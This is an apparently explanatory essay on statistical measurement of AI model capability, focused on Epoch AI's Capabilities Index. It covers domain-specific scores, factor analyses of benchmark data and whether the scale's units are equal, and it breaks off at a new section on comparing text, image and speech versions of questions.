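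Benchmark results can't determine the scale's zero or unit. If we add 100 to every ability and every difficulty, the differences between them stay the same. If we double every ability and difficulty and halve every slope, the slope times the difference between ability and difficulty, a(θ − b), stays the same. Neither change affects the predictions, so no further testing could favor one version, and researchers have to choose both the zero and the unit by convention.

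### Stitching 38 benchmarks together

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies this approach to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Its equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic curve, C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The slope now depends on the mix of questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, a model that can solve one can solve most of them, and the curve is steep. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallower curve.

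The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. They left out models with three or fewer scores, which do little to connect the benchmarks. Epoch ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions, but many scores came from outside sources that gave different models different prompts and tools. To fix the scale's zero and unit, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense sentence puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1.

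On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. Ratios between these numbers are meaningless, as they are with degrees Celsius. GPT-5's number is 1.66 times GPT-4's on this scale, but only 1.19 times GPT-4's on Epoch's current scale.

We can work out a prediction by hand with figures from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which uses the same equation on that current scale. GPT-5 has a capability of 150. WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, so C − D is 4.6 for each. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. Since 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, the predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.368)), or 59%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, which gives 0.966 and a predicted score of 72%. A model at 140 has a higher predicted score on WeirdML (39%) than on ARC-AGI (24%). So even when two benchmarks are equally difficult, a model's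 higher percentage on one doesn't necessarily mean that it is better at that one.

The researchers checked the equation by hiding a tenth of the scores, predicting them from the rest, and repeating this for each tenth (tenfold cross-validation). The predictions accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.86). The typical error was about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to tell GPT-4 from GPT-5 but too large to rank the leading models on a particular benchmark. Much of the 86% comes from unsurprising facts, such as old models doing badly on hard benchmarks.

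A straight line that stops at 0 and 100% predicted the hidden scores as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.87. This result is relevant to whether the scale's units are equal, because the choice of curve affects their spacing.

The estimates don't depend heavily on which benchmarks the researchers included. When they dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the leading models' rate of improvement usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, around the main estimate of 0.55. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which AI developers publicly report results than on the others, a difference of less than three months of progress at the leading models' pace. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced differences that large fairly often, so this is not clear evidence that developers were training for the tests.

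The difficulties of the newest benchmarks are less certain. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and the researchers think they have probably overestimated these difficulties. Small errors in the scores matter a lot there. With a slope of 1, a model that scores 1% is 4.6 units below the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 2% is 3.9 units below, a difference equal to more than a year of progress.

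### Where one number fails

A single capability number misses some differences between models, because on some benchmarks the gaps between actual and predicted scores vary with the developer rather than being random noise. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

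*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for programming and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks, a difference that a single capability number would not show.

### From capability to hours of work

The researchers also tried to give the capability numbers a more familiar meaning by relating them to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated time horizons on software tasks for some of the same models. The researchers fitted a line to about 60% of the models with both numbers and tested it on the rest. The result was

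time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (C = 1.60) and about 3 hours for GPT-5 (C = 2.65). Each increase of 0.19 units in C doubles the time horizon.

The formula makes predictions by regression and is not an alignment or a concordance, so it works in only one direction. Its R² of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, which meets Dorans's criterion and is the same as the correlation between SAT and ACT totals. But these models differ widely in ability, and the correlation would probably be weaker among only the leading ones.

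Single benchmarks mostly predicted time horizons less well. The science benchmark GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model, even though both it and METR's tasks are about software.

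The formula also doesn't estimate time horizons outside software. If a model had a high C because of its mathematics scores, the formula would still convert that C into hours of programming. To find out how long a mathematical task the model could handle, researchers would have to time mathematicians on such tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Epoch AI calls the absolute values meaningless by themselves. It says that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The figures in *A Rosetta Stone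 for AI Benchmarks* are consistent with this. On that paper's scale, the two anchor models are 0.84 units apart and a doubling is 0.19 units, which converts to about 4.5 ECI points.

Until November 2026, Epoch estimated the scores by finding the single set of numbers with the smallest squared errors. It then switched to a Bayesian method, which estimates how probable each possible value is. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch made the change to better justify its uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The new method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

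These probabilities depend on the equation being right. A 99% probability that Astra is "more capable" means that its one general number is 99% likely to be higher, not that Astra is 99% likely to be better at programming.

The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and expects less noise near 0% and 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically vary by 10 percentage points around a predicted 50%, they should vary by 6 around a predicted 90%. Differences near the ends of the scale therefore carry more weight than before. This creates a problem with perfect scores because the logistic curve never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch replaces a score of 100% with 99.9% before fitting. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model predicted to score 99.9% is 11 points higher on the index than one predicted to score 99%. The choice of replacement value can therefore affect the results, as Tim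 H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A model's other scores limit the effect, and Epoch requires at least four of them to be between 10% and 90% after adjusting for guessing and similar factors.

The highest score Bogaart and colleagues report is 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared. At that rate, Fable's 5-point lead represents about four months of progress. By November 17, Epoch AI's *Publications* page listed Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index. Epoch had also tested both on real tasks from its own work, and neither met the standard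 it sets for employees. The index has no human reference point, so a model can set a record on it and still fall short of that standard.

A general index can also underrate specialized models, as Epoch warns. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model built for programming, scored 95.6 in Epoch's September 2026 table, before the revision. LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model roughly a fifth the size, scored about the same. Anyone choosing a programming model by this index could have overlooked DeepSeek Coder.

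### A separate score for each domain

Epoch AI accounts for specialization by recalculating the index for one domain at a time, as described in *Domain-specific ECI*. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index fixed, discards every score from outside the domain, and finds the capability that best fits the remaining scores. A model needs usable scores on at least two benchmarks in the domain to get a result.

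Holding the benchmarks fixed puts the domains on a common scale. Separate analyses of mathematics and software engineering would each have their own arbitrary zero and unit.

Suppose a mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark each have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 73% in mathematics and 50% in programming. The logarithm of its odds in mathematics is 1. Dividing that by the slope puts the model's capability 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, at 160. Its programming score puts its capability at 150, equal to the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting one capability to both scores gives about 155.

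This model has a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. Epoch explains that a model with such scores does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on other benchmarks. The 5-point gap understates the difference between mathematics and programming, which is 10 points here, because the mathematics scores also count toward the general index.

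A higher Math ECI doesn't mean that the model solves a larger share of mathematics problems than programming problems. If the programming benchmark had a difficulty of 130 instead of 150, the same model would score 88% on it, compared with 73% in mathematics. Its programming score on the index would still be 150, because the index accounts for the fact that other models also score higher on the easier benchmark.

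The score also doesn't show how the model compares with people. Epoch AI notes that the method reflects how difficult tasks are on average for AI models, not for humans. If every model could do university mathematics but only beginners' programming, the difficulty estimates would adjust, and a typical model would still get about the same score in both domains. A domain score therefore has much in common with battery scaling. It shows whether a model is stronger in a domain than the usual pattern among the models in Epoch's data would suggest.

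Within that limit, the scores support comparisons between different models in different domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, using figures from before the Bayesian revision, gives Astra 170 in mathematics, 164 in software engineering and 166 overall. Claude Fable 5.1 has 167 in software engineering and 164 overall. Astra could be called slightly better at mathematics than Fable 5.1 is at software engineering, in the sense that its mathematics results are those of a 170 model and Fable's software results are those of a 167 model. But the 3-point difference is weak evidence, because the 90% intervals for the leading models' general scores in Epoch's September table were about 6 points wide, and domain scores use fewer benchmarks.

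A gap between a model's score in one domain and its general score is more convincing when it recurs across generations. Epoch finds that most generations of Claude models have done better in software engineering than expected from their general scores, and one noisy benchmark would be unlikely to produce that advantage repeatedly. Their mathematics scores used to lag behind their general scores, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the two are within a point of each other.

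### Why the scores can't compare progress between domains

Epoch warns against plotting Math ECI and software ECI over time to see which field is advancing faster, because its method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Suppose the general index puts an old model at 130 and a new one at 150. Math ECI and software ECI would then each be scaled to rise by about 20 points, even if models had improved more in one field than in the other.

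| Benchmark | Old model's score | New model's score | Increase in odds of success | Slope in the general index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20% | 80% | 16 times | 0.139 |
| Programming | 33% | 67% | 4 times | 0.069 |

Performance rose much more on the mathematics benchmark than on the programming benchmark. But the general analysis gives each model only one capability score, so the same 20-point gain has to account for both rises. The analysis therefore gives the mathematics benchmark twice the slope, while both benchmarks get a difficulty of 140. When we hold these values fixed and estimate capability from either benchmark alone, the old model gets 130 and the new one gets 150. These estimates don't show the faster improvement in mathematics because the steeper slope already accounts for it.

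The slope could also be steeper because the mathematics questions are all about equally hard, so models become able to answer most of them at about the same time, while the programming questions vary more in difficulty. In that case the two abilities might have grown equally. The scores in the table fit both explanations, and adding more models doesn't help tell them apart if they all follow the same trend.

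Epoch's last step has the same effect. It rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, so GPT-5's lead is 20 points in every domain by definition. If Math ECI and software ECI both rise by 14 points next year, a forecaster can't conclude that AI improved equally in both domains.

Domain scores still show departures from the shared trend, such as when the mathematics scores of one developer's models move from below their general scores to above them, or when a single model jumps ahead in one domain. They can show that a model has gained in mathematics relative to other models, but not that AI as a whole has gained more in mathematics than in programming.

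### The cybersecurity score

The procedure needs benchmarks that already have estimated difficulties and slopes from the general index, and almost no cybersecurity benchmarks had them. Epoch therefore added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and re-estimated everything together, using its older, non-Bayesian method. Models that had taken both cybersecurity and general benchmarks connected the two sets, as model X did in the earlier example. Epoch then held the new difficulties and slopes fixed and estimated each model's Cyber ECI from its cybersecurity scores.

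An analysis of the 34 cybersecurity benchmarks alone would have produced a scale unrelated to the general index. But if the joint analysis combines them with the 41 benchmarks in the current general index, cybersecurity makes up 34 of the 75, and each model's single capability score depends much more on cybersecurity than the published general ECI does.

Epoch still displays the published general scores next to the cybersecurity ones, although the two come from separate analyses that use different benchmarks and statistical methods. If a model has a Cyber ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, part of the gap could come from those differences. The cybersecurity scores may also lag behind updates to the general index, and some models have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI.

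Comparisons within cybersecurity avoid most of these problems. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model (one anyone can download) scored about the same in October 2026 as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Both scores are on the same cybersecurity scale, so the comparison doesn't depend on how that scale relates to mathematics or to general capability.

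### What results on single questions would change

Most uses of IRT start from answers to individual questions, but Epoch starts from each model's average score on a benchmark. Epoch wanted to cover a wide range of tasks, and many benchmarks don't have question-level results available. As a result, MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with roughly 16,000 questions, contributes one score per model, the same as a much smaller benchmark.

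*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight. Suppose a model's results on four benchmarks each suggest a capability of 150, and a fifth suggests 160. If all five count equally, the model gets 152. If the makers of the fifth benchmark had published its two halves separately, the model would get 153.3 for the same answers. A split like this would matter even more in a domain score based on only two benchmarks.

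Uneven coverage causes a similar bias. The researchers acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning and cover only part of economically useful work, so the "general" capability score leans the same way. A model that is unusually good at mathematics gets a higher general score than it would with a more balanced set, and its advantage in mathematics looks smaller as a result. Users can choose their own benchmarks or give some more weight, but each benchmark still needs results from enough models that were also tested on other benchmarks.

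If researchers had results on individual questions, they could count each question once, regardless of how the questions are grouped into benchmarks. They could also sort questions by the skill they require instead of by benchmark, so the biology questions in a general science test could contribute to a biology score. They could find faulty questions, such as those that strong models get wrong and weak models get right. And they could measure how much the difficulty of questions varies within a benchmark, which is one of the two explanations for a steep slope.

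That still wouldn't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics or programming. If mathematical ability has grown faster in all models, mathematics questions will separate old models from new ones more sharply, and an analysis with one capability per model will give those questions steeper slopes. An analysis with a separate ability for each domain would avoid this, but we couldn't tell from correct and incorrect answers, however many we had, how many points in mathematics equal one in programming.

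## Do AI benchmarks share one ability, and are its units equal?

Any single capability scale assumes that benchmarks mostly reflect one ability, because otherwise a model's score would depend on which benchmarks were included. Measuring the pace of progress also requires an interval scale, meaning one with equal units. Existing benchmark scores provide fairly good evidence that one number captures most of the differences between models, but much weaker evidence that its units are equal.

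### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models they have in common. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's notes on its analysis swap the last two figures, but only the order given here fits its statement that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.) A model's rank on a programming benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark does.

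These correlations are not high by the standards of educational testing. If we apply Dorans's formula, knowing one score reduces uncertainty about the other by 39% when the correlation is 0.79 and by 27% when it is 0.68. Dorans suggests a reduction of at least half before one score can stand in for another.

The correlations also depend on which models were tested. METR's time horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and Epoch points out that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. These models are more alike, so their rankings are more likely to differ between benchmarks.

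### Components and factors

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. Suppose two benchmarks have the same spread of scores and correlate at 0.8. The sum of the two scores then captures 90% of the total variance, and the difference between them captures the other 10%. The sum is the first principal component and the difference is the second. If n benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is

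(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If ten benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.73, the first principal component explains 76% of the variance in their scores. A large first component therefore follows from the strong correlations and isn't additional evidence that the benchmarks share one ability.

Factor analysis explains correlations between benchmarks by assuming that each score is a mixture of hidden factors shared by several benchmarks and a remainder specific to one benchmark. A benchmark's loading measures how strongly it depends on a factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings, so three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. If two programming benchmarks correlate more strongly than their loadings imply, they have something else in common, and the analyst needs another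 factor to account for it.

Analysts have to decide how many factors to keep. In parallel analysis, a common method, they keep a factor only if it is larger than the factors random numbers would produce in a table of the same size.

### One large factor and something more

Early studies of language models found different numbers of factors. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, recounts that Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks, while Ilić and Gignac found one general factor in 2024, using 591 models and twelve tests. A later study of 60 models found eight. Different rules for keeping factors explain part of the variation. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, these differences are a sign that the benchmarks don't yet cover enough kinds of ability for factor analysis to work properly. Psychologists needed decades to assemble sets of tests broad enough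 to analyze human abilities this way.

Zhu analyzed scores from twelve benchmarks that the testing company Artificial Analysis had run on 96 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. The first component captured 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which captured 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. But its scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so it does not independently confirm Zhu's result.

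A set of benchmarks can pass this test for a single factor and still contain information that one number misses. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This gain is small but statistically clear, and the three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better. The gain reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, but these were less accurate overall.

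Answers to individual questions show the limits of a single ability more clearly. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures of ability using the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They hid some answers and tested how well each structure could tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, an analysis with a single general ability rated the correct one as more likely to be correct 90% of the time. Adding a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks raised this to 95%. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the general ability is strong and stable, but that assuming it is the only one is untenable.

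Hardy and colleagues also found a case where two abilities move in opposite directions. Models set up for chat did much better on the part of IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, that the general factor doesn't explain, but worse on the corresponding part of MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. A single number can't represent this trade-off. It matters most at the top of the leaderboard, where only one model in the top 1% stayed there when the researchers ranked models by the general factor instead of the published average.

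In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham (2025) found a smaller general component, which explained about half of the variance in the data behind the ECI. A second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models with high values on this second component did well at operating computers and using tools, but badly at vision and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models with the highest values were all from Anthropic's Claude family, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The second component therefore seems to reflect the priorities of particular developers.

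Most of this evidence concerns text. Zhu excluded the only benchmark with images from the main analysis because too few models had been tested on it, and Hardy and colleagues used six benchmarks, all of them text-only. A strong common factor among text benchmarks can't show that a model's ability with text carries over to images or speech.

### A general ability or a general improvement?

Benchmarks can share a large factor even if the abilities they measure are unrelated. Suppose we test equal numbers of old and new models on mathematics and programming. The old ones average 40% on both tests and the new ones average 80%. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two scores are uncorrelated. Across all the models, the two scores correlate at 0.8, and the first principal component captures 90% of the variance, because developers improved both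 abilities between the generations.

Burnham describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at very different tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Burnham finds examples of both in the history of AI. The program AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else, while language models trained on ordinary web text overtook systems that specialized in particular language tasks.

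If mathematics and programming benchmarks draw on one shared ability, the relationship between their scores should still hold for next year's models. If the scores are related only because developers have been improving both at similar rates, the relationship will hold only as long as they continue to do so.

There is good evidence that the common factor is related to a model's size and release date. In the models Ilić and Gignac studied, the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values). Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that factor analysis of language models often recovers little more than their size. Kearns built an alternative in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. This alternative fitted the data better and no longer had a dominant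 factor. The size of most leading models is secret, so Zhu used release date instead. Removing its effect lowered the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 75% to 60%, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true drop could be zero.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component captured 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The drop is consistent with developers starting to specialize. But the later group contained only four models, and a benchmark loses much of its correlation with others once most models score near 100% on it.

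None of these results can show which of Burnham's two worlds we are in. Larger and newer models might do better on everything because size and better training raise one general ability, or because they raise many abilities separately. If we remove the effect of size or date, we also remove any general ability that grew with it. Even among models of the same size and date, scores could correlate strongly because some developers are good at everything.

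Psychologists have had the same dispute about people since the early twentieth century. Krakauer distinguishes general intelligence as a statistical pattern from the cause of that pattern. Thomson proposed in 1916 that the pattern needs no single cause, because different tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. If there are 100 unrelated abilities and each test uses a random 60 of them, two tests will share about 36 and correlate at about 0.6.

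A training experiment could distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. A developer could take two copies of a model, train one further on programming alone, and test both on fields that have no material in common with that training. The extra training would improve the model in those fields in the deep world, but only in programming in the contingent world. Burnham suggests a weaker test that people outside the companies could try. They would find an unusual task that no developer has prepared for and check whether models rank on it as they do on the general factor. However, outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of task.

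For now, Burnham takes the pattern in Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

### The measurement model helps define the ability

The number of abilities an analysis finds also depends on how its authors define capability. Jo and Wilson compare several theories. Averaging a model's scores treats every question as equally informative, while IRT does not. In a cognitive diagnostic model, researchers list the skills each question requires and estimate which ones the test-taker has. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Researchers must also decide whether a test-taker needs all the listed skills or just one.

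Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven open models on eight tasks. One model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but IRT gave it a lower ability estimate on the sarcasm task because those questions were easier. Two of the theories estimate separate skills. The one that included world knowledge gave the models much higher social reasoning scores than the other, because it could attribute some of their mistakes to missing knowledge.

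Jo and Wilson conclude that different theories define different capabilities, whose scores are not directly comparable. A claim that a model is as good at social reasoning as at spelling could therefore be true under one theory and false under another, even though the model's answers are the same. Jo and Wilson recommend analyzing results under several plausible theories and reporting where the conclusions differ.

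### Many scales fit the same scores

Even if all benchmarks reflected exactly one ability, we would still need a reason to treat a gain from 1 to 2 as equal to a gain from 2 to 3.

The ECI's formula predicts a score from a benchmark's slope α and the difference between capability C and difficulty D. We can replace every capability with K = e^C and every difficulty with L = e^D, where e is about 2.718. If we also change the formula to

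score = K^α / (K^α + L^α)

every prediction stays exactly the same. The table shows this for a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 on the original scale and a slope of 1.

| Model | Capability on the original scale | Capability on the new scale | Predicted score on either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| Q | 2 | 7.4 | 50% |
| R | 3 | 20.1 | 73% |

Q is halfway between P and R on the original scale, but on the new scale the step from P to Q is 4.7 and the step from Q to R is 12.7. Both scales fit any set of results equally well, so more testing can't show which one has equal units. The same is true of any other change that keeps the models in order, because we can always adjust the curve to compensate. Such changes can do more than move the zero or resize the unit, which would leave Q halfway between P and R.

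Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear and says that changes in its slope over time indicate faster or slower progress, but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the ECI's steps are equal because of the chosen formula, not because of anything researchers have discovered about AI. He compares the index to traditional IQ tests, which convert people's ranks to a bell curve, so the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 115 and 130 by definition.

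Lewis cites *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. The paper suggests that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress feel more gradual, or that the estimates for older models are unreliable because those models have fewer benchmark scores. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the formula gives no reason to expect equal steps to feel equally impressive.

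He accepts that the choice of curve barely affects the broad shape of Epoch's graphs. It affects the size of particular gaps more. With a slope of 1, the logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%. The straight line that fitted Epoch's data just as well would make the first rise about one and a half times as large as the second.

### Which domain is advancing faster?

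Suppose that in one year the best models rise from 1 to 2 in biology and from 2 to 3 in programming on a shared scale, so both domains advance equally. If we exponentiate the scores, biology gains 4.7 and programming 12.7, so programming is advancing almost three times as fast. If we take logarithms of the original scores, biology gains 0.69 and programming 0.41, so biology is advancing faster. Someone who claims that AI is improving faster in one domain than in another therefore needs a reason for choosing the scale as well as good data.

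Some comparisons don't depend on this choice. Suppose programming rises from 1 to 3 while biology rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Programming has covered the whole range that biology covered and more, so its gain is larger on every scale that preserves order. But this reasoning works only if the two domains share a scale. If each has its own, we can stretch the biology scale alone until biology's gain is larger. Epoch's scores for separate domains don't help here, because its method makes them all rise at the same overall pace.

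The essay *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* advises checking the units before drawing conclusions about progress. It suggests showing how much models have improved by placing examples of their work side by side.

### Can the data fix the units?

Defenders of an interval scale can reply that benchmark results contain more information than a ranking of models. In a Rasch model, every question has the same slope. If that slope is 1, a one-unit gain multiplies a test-taker's odds of success by 2.7 on every question, easy or hard, so equal gains have a definite meaning.

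Additive conjoint measurement, a branch of measurement theory, supports this reply without assuming any particular curve. Suppose model P scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model Q scores 50% on a hard one. Replacing P with Q exactly offsets the change to the harder benchmark. If Q scores 73% on the easy benchmark and model R scores 73% on the hard one, replacing Q with R offsets that same change. We can therefore call the two improvements equal, knowing only which scores matched. If trade-offs like these agree throughout a sufficiently rich set of results, we can give models and benchmarks numbers that combine by subtraction, with only the zero and the unit left to choose.

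This doesn't make the exponential scale wrong, because both scales describe the same trade-offs. On the exponential scale, the improvements from P to Q and from Q to R are equal ratios instead of equal differences. But the reply does show that someone who calls the two improvements equal can point to a fact about the results.

The ECI doesn't meet the conditions for this reply. If capability and difficulty combine by subtraction, a benchmark that is harder than another for one model must be harder for every model. But Epoch's estimates imply that a model at 140 should score lower on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, while GPT-5, at 150, should score higher. With Epoch's slopes for these benchmarks, a 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, so an ECI point doesn't represent a fixed improvement in the odds.

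The remaining assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. Lewis doubts that this holds for tests of such different tasks. Data can sometimes show which curve fits. Chess organizations, for example, changed the curve behind their ratings when weaker players won more often than the old curve predicted. But the possible curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where benchmark results are usually too noisy to distinguish them.

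Epoch could in principle build an index from benchmarks with nearly identical slopes. Lewis grants that this index might have an interval scale, but the scale would measure success at answering benchmark questions. We still wouldn't know how that success relates to ability in mathematics or biology.

Lewis also describes a puzzle from the psychologist Joel Michell. If every question separated test-takers perfectly, so that everyone above a certain ability passed and everyone below it failed, the results would show only how test-takers rank. Information about the distances between their abilities comes from people sometimes failing questions they could have answered. It seems strange that a better test would lose this information. Lewis suggests that a question whose pass rate rises gradually with ability may carry more information than one with a sharp cutoff. This resolves the puzzle only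 if the gradual rise reflects ability rather than measurement noise.

### The acceleration of 2024

In 2024, AI progress seemed to speed up on two measures. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the highest ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit had the bend in April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which Epoch rounds to a 90% increase. On METR's time horizon, Epoch found that progress accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

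If 5 ECI points always corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, both measures would have sped up by the same percentage. Suppose the 5-point figure held before the bend. The time horizon was then doubling about 1.7 times a year, and a 40% acceleration would raise this to 2.3. With ECI now rising 15.5 points a year, each doubling would correspond to 6.7 points, so at least one scale's units would have changed relative to the other's.

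However, the data are too uncertain to establish that. Only 17 models set a new record in this period, and Epoch's 90% interval for the ECI acceleration runs from about 30% to 210%, which includes METR's 40%. The interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

The choice of scale can explain a gradual acceleration more easily than a sudden one. Steady progress looks like continuous acceleration on the exponential scale. But a smooth change of scale stretches the scores just before and just after a sudden bend by almost the same amount, so the bend remains. It is hard to tell which kind of acceleration occurred with so few records. Epoch notes that it didn't compare its bent line with smooth exponential growth.

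Lewis suggests that the measures themselves changed in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and reasoning models were especially good at these. Suppose models gain 10 points in reasoning and 2 points in recalling facts every year. An index that weights the two equally rises by 6 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of reasoning to three quarters, the index rises by 8 points a year, even though models improve at each ability as fast as before. Units that seem equal can therefore change when benchmarks measure more than one ability and the mix of abilities shifts.

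In support of this, Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about one and a half times as steep as those of older benchmarks. He proposes a similar explanation for METR's results. METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the best models moved from one set to the other at around the time of the acceleration. If he is right, the two measures share a distortion, and their agreement does not independently confirm that progress sped up.

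Lewis calls his own evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may simply be better at separating models, in which case the ECI's formula would account for their steeper slopes correctly. Epoch also found an acceleration on mathematics benchmarks alone, though not on WeirdML alone. Recalculating the index using only older or only newer benchmarks could test the explanation, but Lewis didn't try this because so few scores would be left that noise could hide a real acceleration.

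## Is the same problem equally hard in text, images and speech?

A model may score differently in two domains because the tests contain different questions. Modalities can be compared more cleanly, because evaluators can give a model the same question twice, once as text and once as a picture or a recording. If both versions contain the same information, a gap between the scores can't come from different content. Ordinary image benchmarks such as GeoBench don't allow this comparison, because a model could do badly either because it reads images poorly or because it doesn't know the subject.

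### The same question as text and as a picture

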